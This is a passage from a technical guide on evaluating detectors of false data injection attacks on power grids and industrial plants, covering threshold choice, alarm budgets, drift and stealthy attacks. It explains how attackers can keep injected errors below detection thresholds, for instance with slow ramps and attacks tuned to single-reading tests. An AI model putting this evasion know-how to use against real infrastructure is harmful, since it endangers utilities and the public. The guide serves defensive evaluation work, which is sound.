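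real power = 573 × sin θ

reactive power = 573 × (1 − cos θ)

The true angle is 5 degrees, and the attacker wants it to look larger. These are the changes to the line's readings that each model requires:

| Planted error | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 10 MW | 9.95 MW and 1.0 MVAr |
| 10 degrees | 100 MW | 98.4 MW and 17.3 MVAr |

An attacker who relies on the linear model does not change the reactive-power reading. A one-degree error makes that reading wrong by only 1 MVAr (the unit of reactive power), which meter noise could easily hide. A ten-degree error makes it wrong by 17.3 MVAr, and a nonlinear bad-data test would probably raise an alarm. The difference between the linear and nonlinear models matters most for large attacks, which are also likely to do the most harm.

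Hoque and colleagues measured the gap on a 14-bus grid with a nonlinear state estimator. The bad-data test flagged attacks designed on the linear model until the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout. An attacker who used the nonlinear equations could plant an error of 4 degrees without being flagged, and the test statistic averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack. This also worked on the 118-bus grid.

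A nonlinear attack requires more knowledge, because the right changes depend on the current state of the grid as well as its layout. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can learn the necessary patterns from many past measurements. They present this as a worst case and expect the attack to weaken if the attacker has less data or can reach fewer meters.

An evaluator should therefore run every supposedly stealthy attack through a nonlinear estimator before counting it as a success. Hoque and colleagues did not run this check on the evasions that cut macro-F1 to 0.33 and recall to 0.26. Islam and Shihavuddin's consistent attacks follow the nonlinear equations, so they are firmer evidence that feasible attacks can evade detection, although the researchers did not measure the harm to the grid.

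Evaluators also need to report how much the attacker knows. When Hoque and colleagues varied this knowledge on the linear model, the easiest attacker to detect was one with partial knowledge, who made large changes that were not quite consistent with each other. Testing only against such an attacker would make a detector look better than it is.

### What each data source can reveal

The detector that read only packet headers missed most manipulated values, because those values do not appear in the headers. To see which data each kind of attack does show up in, Hoque and colleagues compared three classes of attack on the 14-bus grid, using the linear model:

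- A structural attack disturbs the pattern of network messages but leaves the measurements consistent.
- A crude value attack changes measurements without knowledge of the grid, which makes the average residual about 17 times larger.
- A stealthy injection leaves the residual unchanged.

They trained detectors on a mixture of all three, using network features, the residuals of state estimation, or both. They set each threshold on separate normal data to give a false-positive rate of 5%. Averaged over 20 runs, the recall for each class was:

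| Data | Structural | Crude value change | Stealthy injection | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.062 |

The recalls of 0.06 and 0.07 are no better than chance. Combining the two sources covers both the structural and the crude attacks, but neither source contains a sign of a stealthy injection, so a larger model or more training would not help. The network features were simulated, however, so the perfect recall for structural attacks is weak evidence of performance on real traffic.

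Some detectors can find a stealthy injection. The random forest that scored 0.97 before the evasion was detecting injections of the same form. It received the measurements themselves, which can show that the grid is in an unusual state even when the residual is normal. On the nonlinear 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues also compared the estimated state with the patterns it usually follows. This test raised an alarm once the planted error reached about 0.36 degrees, although the residual had not changed. An attacker could still try to imitate a normal pattern across many buses.

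Before attributing low recall to the model, an evaluator should check whether the attack changes anything in the model's inputs. If it does not, the operator needs another source of data to detect the attack.

### The case for unrestricted tests

Evaluators often cannot restrict a test to feasible attacks, because many datasets lack the information needed to build them. Hoque and colleagues' main dataset, for instance, does not include the grid's layout. An evaluator may also get the restrictions wrong by assuming that an intruder cannot reach a sensor that is in fact exposed. Some models also receive inputs that no bad-data test checks, such as the weather forecasts that a load forecaster downloads.

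Unrestricted tests also give an upper bound on damage. If no change within a budget can fool a model, then no feasible change within that budget can either. A model that fails an unrestricted test may still withstand every feasible attack, so a low score is a reason to run a feasible attack next but is not yet evidence of a practical threat.

The bound is only as good as the search for the worst case. Besides the two attacks that cut their main detector's macro-F1 from 0.96 to 0.67 and 0.34, Hoque and colleagues tried two weaker ones, all with a budget of 0.1σ:

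| Attack | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after retraining on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Transferred from a neural network | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adapted to the detector, physical features only | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adapted to the detector, physical and network features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

An evaluator who stopped after the transferred attack would have put the worst-case score at about 0.80. The much lower score in the last row requires an attacker who can set network features directly. A real intruder could influence those features only indirectly.

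The bound also covers only changes within the budget. A consistent injection can move some readings much further than 0.1σ without setting off the bad-data test, so a model that passes the unrestricted test may still fail against a large feasible attack. The evaluator should therefore limit feasible attacks by the sensors an intruder could reach and the error they could introduce into the estimate of the grid's state, not by the budget from the unrestricted test.

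## Setting a detection threshold and justifying it

Every recall and false-positive rate reported so far depends on a threshold, and an evaluator should be able to explain how they chose it. The easiest choice is the software's default, which is set without regard to how many alarms it will cause. On the MSU/ORNL data, five of the weak detectors that Islam and Shihavuddin trained on eight inputs flagged between 54% and 65% of normal observations at the default threshold, before anyone attacked the detectors. Better grounds for a threshold are a model of the meter noise, past scores from normal operation, the number of alarms operators can handle, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

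### A chi-square limit from assumed noise

The threshold for the bad-data test comes from theory. The operator divides each residual by the standard deviation of that meter's noise, squares the results and adds them up. If the grid model is correct and the noise is normal with the assumed standard deviations, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, for m readings and n state values. The operator chooses a false-positive rate and looks up the threshold that the sum would exceed at that rate.

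The three-meter grid has two degrees of freedom, so the chance that the sum exceeds x is e^(−x/2). For a 1% rate, x is 9.2, and the limit on the residual's length is √9.2 (about 3.03) times the standard deviation of one meter. The 5 MW limit in that example therefore suits meters with a standard deviation of about 1.65 MW.

The 14-bus grid that Hoque and colleagues simulated with the nonlinear model has 72 readings and 27 state values, which leaves 45 degrees of freedom and puts the 1% threshold at about 70. Islam and Shihavuddin's test, also set to 1%, flagged 1.2% and 1.3% of the normal snapshots on their two grids. With 2,880 normal snapshots per grid, that is about 35 and 37 alarms instead of the expected 29, a difference that chance could explain. Simulated results should agree this closely because the simulator draws the noise from the distribution that the test assumes.

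Real meters may be noisier than the operator believes. If the standard deviation were 10% larger than assumed, the sum would be 21% larger on average, and the false-positive rate at a threshold of 70 would rise from 1% to about 9.5%. The relative error is larger at stricter thresholds, where a nominal rate of 0.05% would become about 1.4%. Wrong line impedances can have a similar effect. A quick check is to average the sum over many normal runs, which should give a value close to the number of degrees of freedom.

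Hoque and colleagues use a second common rule, which raises a flag if any normalised residual exceeds three standard deviations. One residual exceeds this limit in 0.27% of normal runs. With 72 residuals, at least one could exceed it in up to 18% of normal runs, so the false-alarm rate for a whole grid can be much higher than for one meter.

### Thresholds from past normal scores

No theory gives the distribution of a neural network's scores, so evaluators run the detector on attack-free data and set the threshold at the maximum score, a high percentile, or the mean plus some number of standard deviations.

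An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. If it is trained only on normal readings, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. In *Training Strategies for Autoencoder-based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020) compared thresholds set at several percentiles of this error with one set at its maximum. They simulated a 118-bus grid with hourly European load data and took the thresholds from 8,743 normal observations. They then tested the detector on later stages of the data split, both unaltered and with a stealthy injection that lowered the apparent flow on one line by 10%.

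| Threshold | Expected false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96th percentile | 4% | 7.95% | 96.16% |
| 98th percentile | 2% | 5.75% | 92.88% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 3.01% | 91.78% |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.5% | 1.92% | 89.59% |
| Maximum | about 0.01% | 0.00% | 67.67% |

Wang and colleagues chose the 99th percentile as the threshold, partly because it gave a good balance between recall and false alarms in the test results. But the measured false-positive rate was three times the expected rate, which at one decision an hour would mean about 264 false alarms a year instead of 88.

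All the published percentages are whole multiples of 1/365, which suggests they come from 365 test observations, although the paper describes 8,760. If so, the 3.01% represents 11 false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 5.3%. A true rate of 1% is therefore unlikely, even with such a small sample. The zero in the last row is less informative, because a detector with no false alarms in 365 observations could still have a rate of 0.8%, or 72 false alarms a year.

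The maximum normal score is a fragile threshold because it depends on one observation. In this study it was more than eight times the 99th percentile, and using it instead of the 99.5th percentile lowered recall by 22 percentage points. It also makes the false-positive rate depend on the length of the record rather than on the operator's choice. If normal scores are independent and conditions stay the same, a new score exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). An operator with a week of data would therefore get about one false alarm a week, while one with a year of data would get about one a year.

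*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* (Drayer and Routtenberg, 2018) compares two thresholds for a detector that relies on neighbouring buses normally having similar voltages. The detector splits the estimated voltages into smooth and abrupt patterns across the grid, and its score is the size of the largest abrupt one. One threshold is the maximum score, and the other is the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Drayer and Routtenberg report that the mean-based threshold worked better on a simulated 14-bus grid and note that outliers affect it less.

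The number of standard deviations used to set a threshold does not by itself determine the false-positive rate. With multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2, Drayer and Routtenberg's detector raised false alarms in roughly 50%, 30% and 5% of cases. For a single normally distributed score, the rates would be 31%, 16% and 2.3%. The detector's rates are higher partly because it calculates four scores and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold.

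The shape of the distribution has an even larger effect at strict thresholds. Suppose a detector makes a decision every five minutes and its threshold is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean score. Normally distributed scores would cause about one false alarm a week. Scores with the same mean and standard deviation but an exponential distribution would cause about 27. Setting the threshold at a percentile requires no assumption about the shape, but it needs enough data to include the rare high scores.

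### Fitting the tail

When the data are too few for a strict percentile, an evaluator can fit a curve to the highest normal scores and extrapolate. Extreme-value theory provides the curve. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If a share p of scores exceeds u, the threshold for a false-positive rate q is

τ = u + (s/ξ) × [(p/q)^ξ − 1]

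Here s is the scale of the excesses, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes τ = u + s × ln(p/q).

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 normal scores, or about five weeks of five-minute runs. Of these, 200 exceed 10, by 2 on average. With an exponential tail, the threshold for one false alarm a week (q = 1/2,016) is

10 + 2 × ln(0.02 × 2,016) ≈ 17.4

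The threshold for one false alarm a year is 25.3. With only 200 scores, a ξ of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from zero. If 0.1 is the true value, the weekly threshold would cause about 1.3 false alarms a week and the yearly threshold about 4.5 a year. The extrapolation is therefore reasonable for a weekly rate but doubtful for a yearly one, which extends far beyond the five-week record. Undetected attacks or faults in the "normal" data would also distort the fit, because they are likely to have some of the highest scores.

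### Why the best F1 is not a justification

Some researchers try every threshold on the labelled test data and report the one with the highest F1. An operator could not choose a threshold this way, because nobody has the labels in advance. The score is also too high, because the researcher has fitted the threshold to the test data.

Even with unlimited test data, the best threshold for F1 depends on the share of attacks in that data. The grid detector from the discussion of base rates, whose scores follow two bell curves, shows how much:

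| Data used to maximise F1 | False-positive rate at the best threshold | Recall | False alarms a year on the real grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 2.4% | 0.98 | about 2,500 |
| Real grid, 24 attacked runs a year | 0.005% | 0.53 | about 5 |

Both rows use the same detector and the same rule, but their false alarm counts differ by a factor of about 500. Choosing the threshold on separate validation data would remove the overfitting but would not fix this problem. The best F1 can still be useful as an upper limit on what a model could achieve on that dataset, if the researcher labels it as one.

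### Adding up evidence with a cumulative-sum test

The thresholds above judge each run separately. A small, persistent attack may never produce a single score high enough to raise an alarm, although a long series of slightly high scores would be very unlikely in normal operation. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

ℓₜ is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how likely the current reading is under attack divided by how likely it is in normal operation. It is negative on average without an attack, so g keeps falling back to zero. During an attack it is positive on average, so g climbs until it reaches the threshold h and raises an alarm.

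Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 normally and 1 under attack. Then ℓ is the score minus 0.5. With h = 4, a series of scores might look like this:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| g | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The test raises an alarm at run 7, although none of the scores exceeds 2.33, the threshold for a single-run test with a 1% false-positive rate.

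*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) uses a version of this test. The designer chooses the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms, then sets h to achieve it. If the distributions with and without an attack are known exactly, no other test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter average detection delay in the worst case.

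In practice, nobody knows the attack's distribution in advance, so Kurt and colleagues' detector estimates at every step which meters the attacker has altered and by how much. The designer must also specify the smallest attack worth detecting. A larger minimum or a higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. Kurt and colleagues therefore plot the detection delay against the average time between false alarms, which gives an operator both quantities in units of time.

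For the simple example above, a standard approximation gives these average delays, assuming five-minute runs and independent scores:

| Average time between false alarms | CUSUM threshold h | CUSUM delay | Delay of a single-run test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.8 | 40 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 1 week | 5.8 | 1 hour | 7.6 hours |
| 1 year | 9.7 | 1.6 hours | 6.6 days |

Reducing false alarms from one a week to one a year adds only about 40 minutes to the CUSUM test's detection time but makes the single-run test almost useless. CUSUM's advantage disappears for large attacks. If the attack raised the mean by 4 instead of 1, a single-run test set for one false alarm a week would need 1.3 runs on average to detect it, and the CUSUM test about two. The calculation assumes that the attack lasts and that its size matches what the designer expected.

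### How many alarms operators can handle

The chosen time between false alarms still needs a justification, and alarm-management standards are a natural place to look for one. The main documents are EEMUA 191 (a guide from an association of industrial equipment users), ISA-18.2 (a US standard) and IEC 62682 (its international counterpart). Under their benchmarks for one operator in steady operation, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most that is manageable. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood.

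These figures cover all the alarms an operator receives, so an intrusion detector can account for only a small part of them. One alarm every ten minutes is 48 in an eight-hour shift. Hoque and colleagues' detector for IEC-104 traffic would add about six false alarms a shift, or an eighth of that allowance. The researchers expect a control room to need a much lower rate.

An average alarm rate also hides short bursts of alarms. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. A detector that mistakes a physical disturbance for an attack would add its alarms when operators are already receiving many others. The evaluator should therefore report the largest number of alarms in any ten minutes as well as the average.

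ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. An evaluator can apply this definition by asking what the operator should do when the detector raises an alarm. If nobody can say, the signal belongs in a log or with a security team.

Operators may also stop responding to a detector that is usually wrong, even if it raises few alarms. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants in an experiment roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. With one false alarm a week and one attack a year, that share would be only about 2%. The experiment did not test grid operators, who have training and procedures, but it suggests that the workload benchmarks alone do not justify a threshold. A quick first check, such as comparing a suspicious reading with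 a separate meter, would make it easier for operators to take every alarm seriously.

### Working back from an alarm budget

Suppose operators accept one false alarm a week from a state estimator that runs every five minutes. It runs 2,016 times a week, so the false-positive rate can be at most 1/2,016, or about 0.05%. With 45 degrees of freedom, this requires a chi-square threshold of about 83. A threshold of about 70 would cause about 20 false alarms a week.

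With the stricter threshold, an inconsistent change to the readings would have to be about 23% larger for the test to catch it half the time. That is a small loss of sensitivity for removing 19 of every 20 false alarms. Neither threshold helps detect stealthy injections.

The evaluator then has to show that the detector meets the budget. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 × 2,016, or roughly 6,050, independent normal runs without a false alarm. The test lasts longer if false alarms occur:

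| False alarms during the test | Attack-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 days |
| 1 | 33 days |
| 2 | 44 days |

The evaluator should fix the length of the test in advance, because extending it after each false alarm gives the detector extra chances to pass. A detector that averages one false alarm a week has only a 5% chance of passing a 21-day test that allows none. For an 80% chance, it would have to average about one false alarm every 13 weeks.

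Consecutive runs are rarely independent. A faulty meter or an unusual switching operation can keep the score high for half an hour and produce six flagged runs in a row. The required test length depends on whether the budget limits alarms or flagged runs. If the control room treats the six flags as one alarm, and separate alarms are independent, 21 days is still enough. If every flagged run counts against the budget, and flags come in groups of six on average, the test needs to be six times as long, or 126 days.

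Slower changes are harder to allow for. If false alarms occur mainly on very hot days, 21 days in spring may contain thousands of runs but provide no evidence about the false alarm rate in summer. The evaluator should choose days that cover the main operating conditions and, if possible, compare the number of alarms between them. The evaluator should also test separately how the threshold performs when conditions change after deployment.

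### Target rates and achieved rates

Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds in three of their experiments to give a 5% false-positive rate, then measured the rate on separate normal data. In two of these experiments, which used sequences of estimated grid states, one detector flagged departures from a forecast, another compared the state with its usual patterns, and a third combined the two methods.

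| Experiment | Normal data used to measure the rate | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, single snapshots | about 9,100 snapshots over 20 runs | network data 5.9%, residuals 6.2%, both 6.2% |
| 14-bus grid, sequences | 400 sequences | forecast 4.5%, patterns 5.3%, combined 5.0% |
| 118-bus grid, sequences | 90 sequences | forecast 6.7%, patterns 1.1%, combined 5.6% |

The rates on the 118-bus grid come from too few alarms to be clear evidence that the threshold missed its target, although they look the least accurate. The 1.1% rate is one alarm in 90 sequences, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 6.0%, and the 6.7% rate is six alarms.

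In the snapshot experiment, one run had a false-alarm rate of 8%, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to the small sample. But the averages over 20 runs are also above 5%, so there may be a small upward bias. Interpolating the percentile, as is common, can cause such a bias. With 100 normal scores, new normal observations exceed the interpolated 95th percentile about 5.9% of the time on average. The remedy is to use more normal data or round the threshold up to the next observed score.

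In these experiments, 5% is the chance of a false alarm at each decision for single snapshots, but the chance of at least one in 40 steps for the 118-bus sequences. If steps were five minutes apart, the first rate would produce about 14 false alarms a day and the second about one every 2.8 days.

Any change to the detector also requires a new threshold. When Hoque and colleagues protected their main detector with randomised smoothing, its false-positive rate rose to 9.1%. With half-second windows, that is about 650 false alarms an hour. Its macro-F1 under attack improved from 0.67 to 0.80, but that score alone does not show the increase in false alarms.

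Islam and Shihavuddin set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on MSU/ORNL. Before any attack on the models, LightGBM, XGBoost and logistic regression each flagged less than 1.5% of normal test rows. This is close to the target, but the validation and test rows came from the same recordings, so it is weak evidence that the thresholds would hold on a new recording.

The neural network had no finite threshold that met the 1% false-positive limit. This can happen when a model gives many normal observations the same extreme score, because no threshold can separate them. Evaluators should check for such ties before promising a low false-positive rate, particularly if the software rounds probabilities to 0 or 1.

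If the measured false-alarm rate is too high, the evaluator can raise the threshold. The test data have then been used for calibration, so the evaluator needs another set of normal data to confirm the new threshold.

### Minimum expected cost

An alarm budget limits the number of false alarms but takes no account of what a missed attack would cost. An expected-cost calculation includes both:

yearly cost = A × (1 − R) × M + N × K

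The evaluator calculates the expected annual cost, A(1 − R)M + NK, at each threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest cost. Here A is the expected number of attacks a year, R is the share of attacks that the detector catches in time, M is the cost of a missed attack, N is the number of false alarms a year, and K is the cost of investigating one false alarm.

Suppose a missed attack costs $2 million and a false alarm $1,000. The table shows the yearly cost of three thresholds, in thousands of dollars:

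| Threshold | Recall over attacks | False alarms a year | One attack in 100 years | One in 10 years | One a year | Ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 1,050 | 1,051 | 1,060 | 1,150 | 2,050 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 50 | 53 | 80 | 350 | 3,050 |
| High | 0.60 | 5 | 13 | 85 | 805 | 8,005 |

The best threshold changes from high to medium to low as attacks become more frequent, and the medium threshold is cheapest anywhere between one attack in 11 years and five a year. The evaluator therefore needs only enough evidence to place the attack rate within that range, not a precise probability. The same calculation covers uncertainty about the damage, because the choice depends only on the product of A and M, which is the expected yearly loss without a detector. The medium threshold is best when that loss is between $180,000 and $10 million.

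When the attack rate is uncertain, the formula uses its average, so a small chance of frequent attacks can determine which threshold is cheapest. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90% chance that attacks come once a century and a 10% chance that they come once a year. The average is 0.109 attacks a year. At that rate, the medium threshold is slightly cheaper than the high one, even though the high one would be cheaper in the more likely case.

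Averages are less suitable when the worst outcome is a blackout that would ruin the utility financially. The operator can instead compare how much more each threshold could cost than the best choice. If attacks occur between once a century and once a year, the medium threshold costs at most about $40,000 a year more than the best one, while the high threshold could cost $455,000 more and the low one over $1 million more. The medium threshold is therefore the safest choice even for an operator who won't estimate the probability of an attack, as long as they accept that range and the two costs.

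## Testing the threshold against drift and against an attacker who knows it

A threshold that met its alarm budget on past data can still fail later. Normal operation may change, so that the detector raises far more false alarms than expected, or an attacker may learn the threshold and keep every score just below it. An evaluator has to test for both, because updating the threshold, the usual fix for drift, can make it easier for an attacker to evade the detector.

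### When normal operation changes

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, measured drift with each of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. Four of the detectors (GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF) use neural networks, and the fifth, GeCo, builds process models from normal data. The researchers set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal training data, so each detector should have flagged about 1% of normal readings. On the later SWaT recording, the four neural detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings, and GeCo flagged 1.3%. With one decision every ten seconds, a rate of 80% would mean about 6,900 flagged readings a day, compared with 86 at the intended 1%.

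The preprint does not identify what changed in the plant. But all five detectors monitored the same plant, so how much drift damages a threshold depends on the detector. The ROC area was a poor indicator of these failures. It was between 0.81 and 0.85 for three of the four failing detectors, because attacked readings still tended to score higher than normal ones after nearly all the scores had risen above the threshold. A time-ordered split reveals this kind of failure only if the evaluator sets the threshold on the earlier data and keeps it fixed for the later data.

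### Updating what counts as normal

Shi and colleagues calculate the same kind of score for every detector. If r is the list of p residuals at one moment, and μ and Σ are their average and covariance in normal training data, the score is

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

The score is high when the residuals are unusually large or occur in an unusual combination. μ and Σ are the reference for what counts as normal. One response to drift is to recalculate this reference from recent data. In the preprint, this happens every hour, using a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier.

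As long as the reference still fits, normal readings have an average score of p/2. The researchers' check for drift, which needs no attack labels, takes the median score in each hour of the recording, then divides the median of those hourly values by p/2. A result below 3 means the operator should keep the old reference, and a result above 10 means an update is worth investigating. No pair had a result between 3 and 10.

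| Pairs | Advice from the check | Change in ROC area after an update |
|---|---|---|
| GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD on WADI | update | +0.20 to +0.34 |
| The four neural detectors on SWaT | update | −0.04 to +0.07 |
| NSIBF and GeCo on WADI | keep | −0.06 and −0.10 |
| GeCo on SWaT | keep | −0.37 |
| All five detectors on HAI | keep | −0.09 to 0.00 |

Updating the reference for every pair raised the mean ROC area only from 0.751 to 0.759, because losses elsewhere nearly cancelled the gains on WADI. Updating it only for pairs that the check flagged for an update gave 0.809. The researchers had used the three GDN pairs to choose the cut-offs of 3 and 10, but the result was similar on the other 12 pairs. Their mean was 0.759 without updates, 0.747 with updates everywhere and 0.805 with the check.

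The 15 pairs give only limited support for the check, because nearly all of the gain came from three detectors on a single recording, WADI. The check also used each whole recording, including hours that an operator would not have seen yet. In a trial on short runs of a chemical distillation plant, the check advised updates for 17 recordings. The updates improved results on five of them and worsened results on eight. The check is therefore more useful for prompting an investigation than for triggering updates automatically.

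### How an update absorbs an attack

Updating the threshold this way assumes that recent data is normal, but it may contain an attack. Suppose the threshold is always the 99th percentile of the scores in the 12-hour window, and every attacked reading scores higher than any normal one. Three hours into an attack, two of the window's 12 hours are attack data. The top 1% of the window's scores then all come from the attack and make up only about 6% of its scores, so the detector misses the other 94% of attacked readings. After seven hours, half the window is attack data and the detector flags about 2% of attacked readings.

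SWaT contains an attack that lasts about ten hours. To limit the problem, Shi and colleagues tried pausing the updates of the reference whenever more than 20% of the last hour's readings had very high scores. The threshold itself kept updating during a pause, and no pause could last more than 24 updates in a row. The table gives recall and then the false-positive rate for SWaT, both in percent:

| Detector | Fixed threshold and reference | Only the threshold updated | Both updated, with pauses |
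|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93 / 80 | 16 / 10 | 35 / 1.3 |
| FuSAGNet | 95 / 79 | 20 / 2.0 | 71 / 1.4 |
| TranAD | 93 / 78 | 1 / 2.2 | 7 / 2.1 |
| NSIBF | 94 / 80 | 71 / 3.3 | 40 / 4.7 |
| GeCo | 69 / 1.3 | 16 / 0.7 | 5 / 1.2 |

No update policy was best for every detector. FuSAGNet needed both updates, while NSIBF did better when only the threshold changed. GeCo had no drift problem even without updates, and updating everything cut its recall from 69% to 5% while barely changing its false-positive rate. TranAD flagged attacked readings less often than normal ones when only the threshold was updated. Most of these updates would have looked acceptable from the false-positive rate alone.

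Before an operator lets a detector recalibrate itself in service, the evaluator should replay a recording that includes an attack lasting most of the update window, and report recall for each hour of the attack. Requiring an engineer to approve each update is safer, but the operator gets extra false alarms until the engineer has checked the plant.

On HAI, where the check found no drift, Shi and colleagues also compared their score with GDN's usual one, setting both thresholds for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Their score caught 72% of attacked readings but flagged 2.2% of normal ones, well above the target, while the usual score caught 38% and flagged 0.5%. The researchers then used the labels to choose thresholds that gave both scores a false-positive rate of 1%. Their score was still better, catching 67% of attacked readings against 43%.

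### The greatest undetected damage

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold stays below it, so recall is zero at every setting and cannot measure the detector's performance. A lower threshold still helps, since it forces the attacker to make smaller changes. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed a measure of this benefit in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. For each threshold, the evaluator plots the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A detector whose curve lies below another's allows less deviation at the same false-alarm rate.

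The attacker in this test knows the model of the plant, the detection method and the threshold. Suppose the detector predicts each reading from the previous one and compares the residual with a threshold τ. The attacker can then report a value that is wrong by τ at every step, and the errors add up. A cumulative-sum test is harder to exploit. Urbina and colleagues use the version

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

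where rₖ is the residual and δ is an allowance for ordinary errors. The attacker can use up the whole threshold once, with a change of τ + δ, but after that can add only δ per step.

The water tank from the earlier examples shows how much this difference matters. As before, it has 300 m³ of room and gains 50 m³ an hour, the high-level warning sounds when the reported level leaves 100 m³ of room, and a worker needs an hour to reach the valve. The detector now checks the level every minute, and in normal operation its residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m³. The attacker under-reports the level by as much as the test allows. For the cumulative-sum test, δ is 0.1 m³ and the thresholds are approximate.

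| Test | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Extra water hidden per hour | High-level warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 0.24 m³ | 1 hour | 14 m³ | 23 minutes before overflow |
| Single reading | 0.34 m³ | 1 day | 20 m³ | 45 minutes after overflow |
| Single reading | 0.39 m³ | 1 week | 23 m³ | 90 minutes after overflow |
| Cumulative sum | 0.75 m³ | 1 week | 6 m³ | 86 minutes before overflow |
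| Cumulative sum | 1.2 m³ | 1 year | 6 m³ | 86 minutes before overflow |

Only the cumulative-sum test gives the worker enough time. Raising its threshold to avoid false alarms gives the attacker only a single extra change of less than half a cubic metre. The hourly figure depends on δ, which has to exceed the average size of a normal residual, here 0.08 m³, or the sum would climb even without an attack. A test that keeps the sign of each residual could use a smaller δ, because normal errors would partly cancel out.

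Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern on a tank in a small water-treatment plant, using 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-reading test, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and they caused many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented an overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That is more than eight false alarms a day, though the researchers consider the rate tolerable. They measured it over eight hours of normal operation, so the estimate is probably based on about three alarms.

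A better model of the plant can limit damage without adding false alarms. In the same plant, an attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage equipment (a pH below 5) when the detector used the most detailed of three models, and less than three minutes when it used either of the other two. None of the models could prevent this entirely.

The two axes of the plot need different sources of data. Urbina and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms on recordings from a real plant, because data from simulations and small testbeds is too clean. The evaluator has to measure damage on a testbed or in a simulation, and only a simulation can safely include attacks that would wreck equipment. The measure also applies only to the variable the evaluator chooses, so a detector that protects the tank level may do little to protect the pH.

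Attackers who plan for a cumulative-sum test can evade it too. Kurt and colleagues describe stealthy attacks designed against such tests and propose countermeasures. One is a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the errors still follow the expected distribution. It might catch a residual that stays at exactly δ every minute, but each additional test adds false alarms, so the evaluator has to set the thresholds for all the tests together.

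### Slow attacks on a grid

On a power grid, an attacker can introduce a false state so gradually that each step looks like an ordinary change in load. Hoque and colleagues tested two detectors against such ramps, using stealthy injections that follow the nonlinear grid equations. The temporal test adds up departures from a forecast based on the recent trend, and the distance test measures how far the state lies from its usual patterns. The table shows, for each rate, the share of 50 attacks that each test detected on the 118-bus grid:

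| Error added per step | Temporal test | Distance test | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° and 0.50° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

A slow ramp evades the temporal test because the predicted trend adapts to the attack. At the slowest rate, the test flagged only about twice as many sequences as it would without an attack. The distance test responds to the size of the planted error, however slowly the error grew, and it had a lower false-alarm rate (1.1%, compared with 6.7% for the temporal test). With 50 attacks, the 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate are about 0.07 to 0.26 for the temporal test and 0.35 to 0.61 for the distance test, so the difference in detection is unlikely to be due to chance.

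At the slowest rate, the combined test did slightly worse than the distance test alone. This may be chance, but the two parts of a combined test also have to share one false-alarm allowance, so adding a detector that doesn't help against a particular attack can lower recall.

The distance test is weak against an attack spread over many buses so that the false state resembles a normal one, although such an attack limits what the attacker can achieve. On the 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues calculated that when an attacker changes only one part of the state, on average 88% of the change (measured by its squared size) falls outside the normal patterns. They did not run a full test against an attacker who coordinates the change across the grid.

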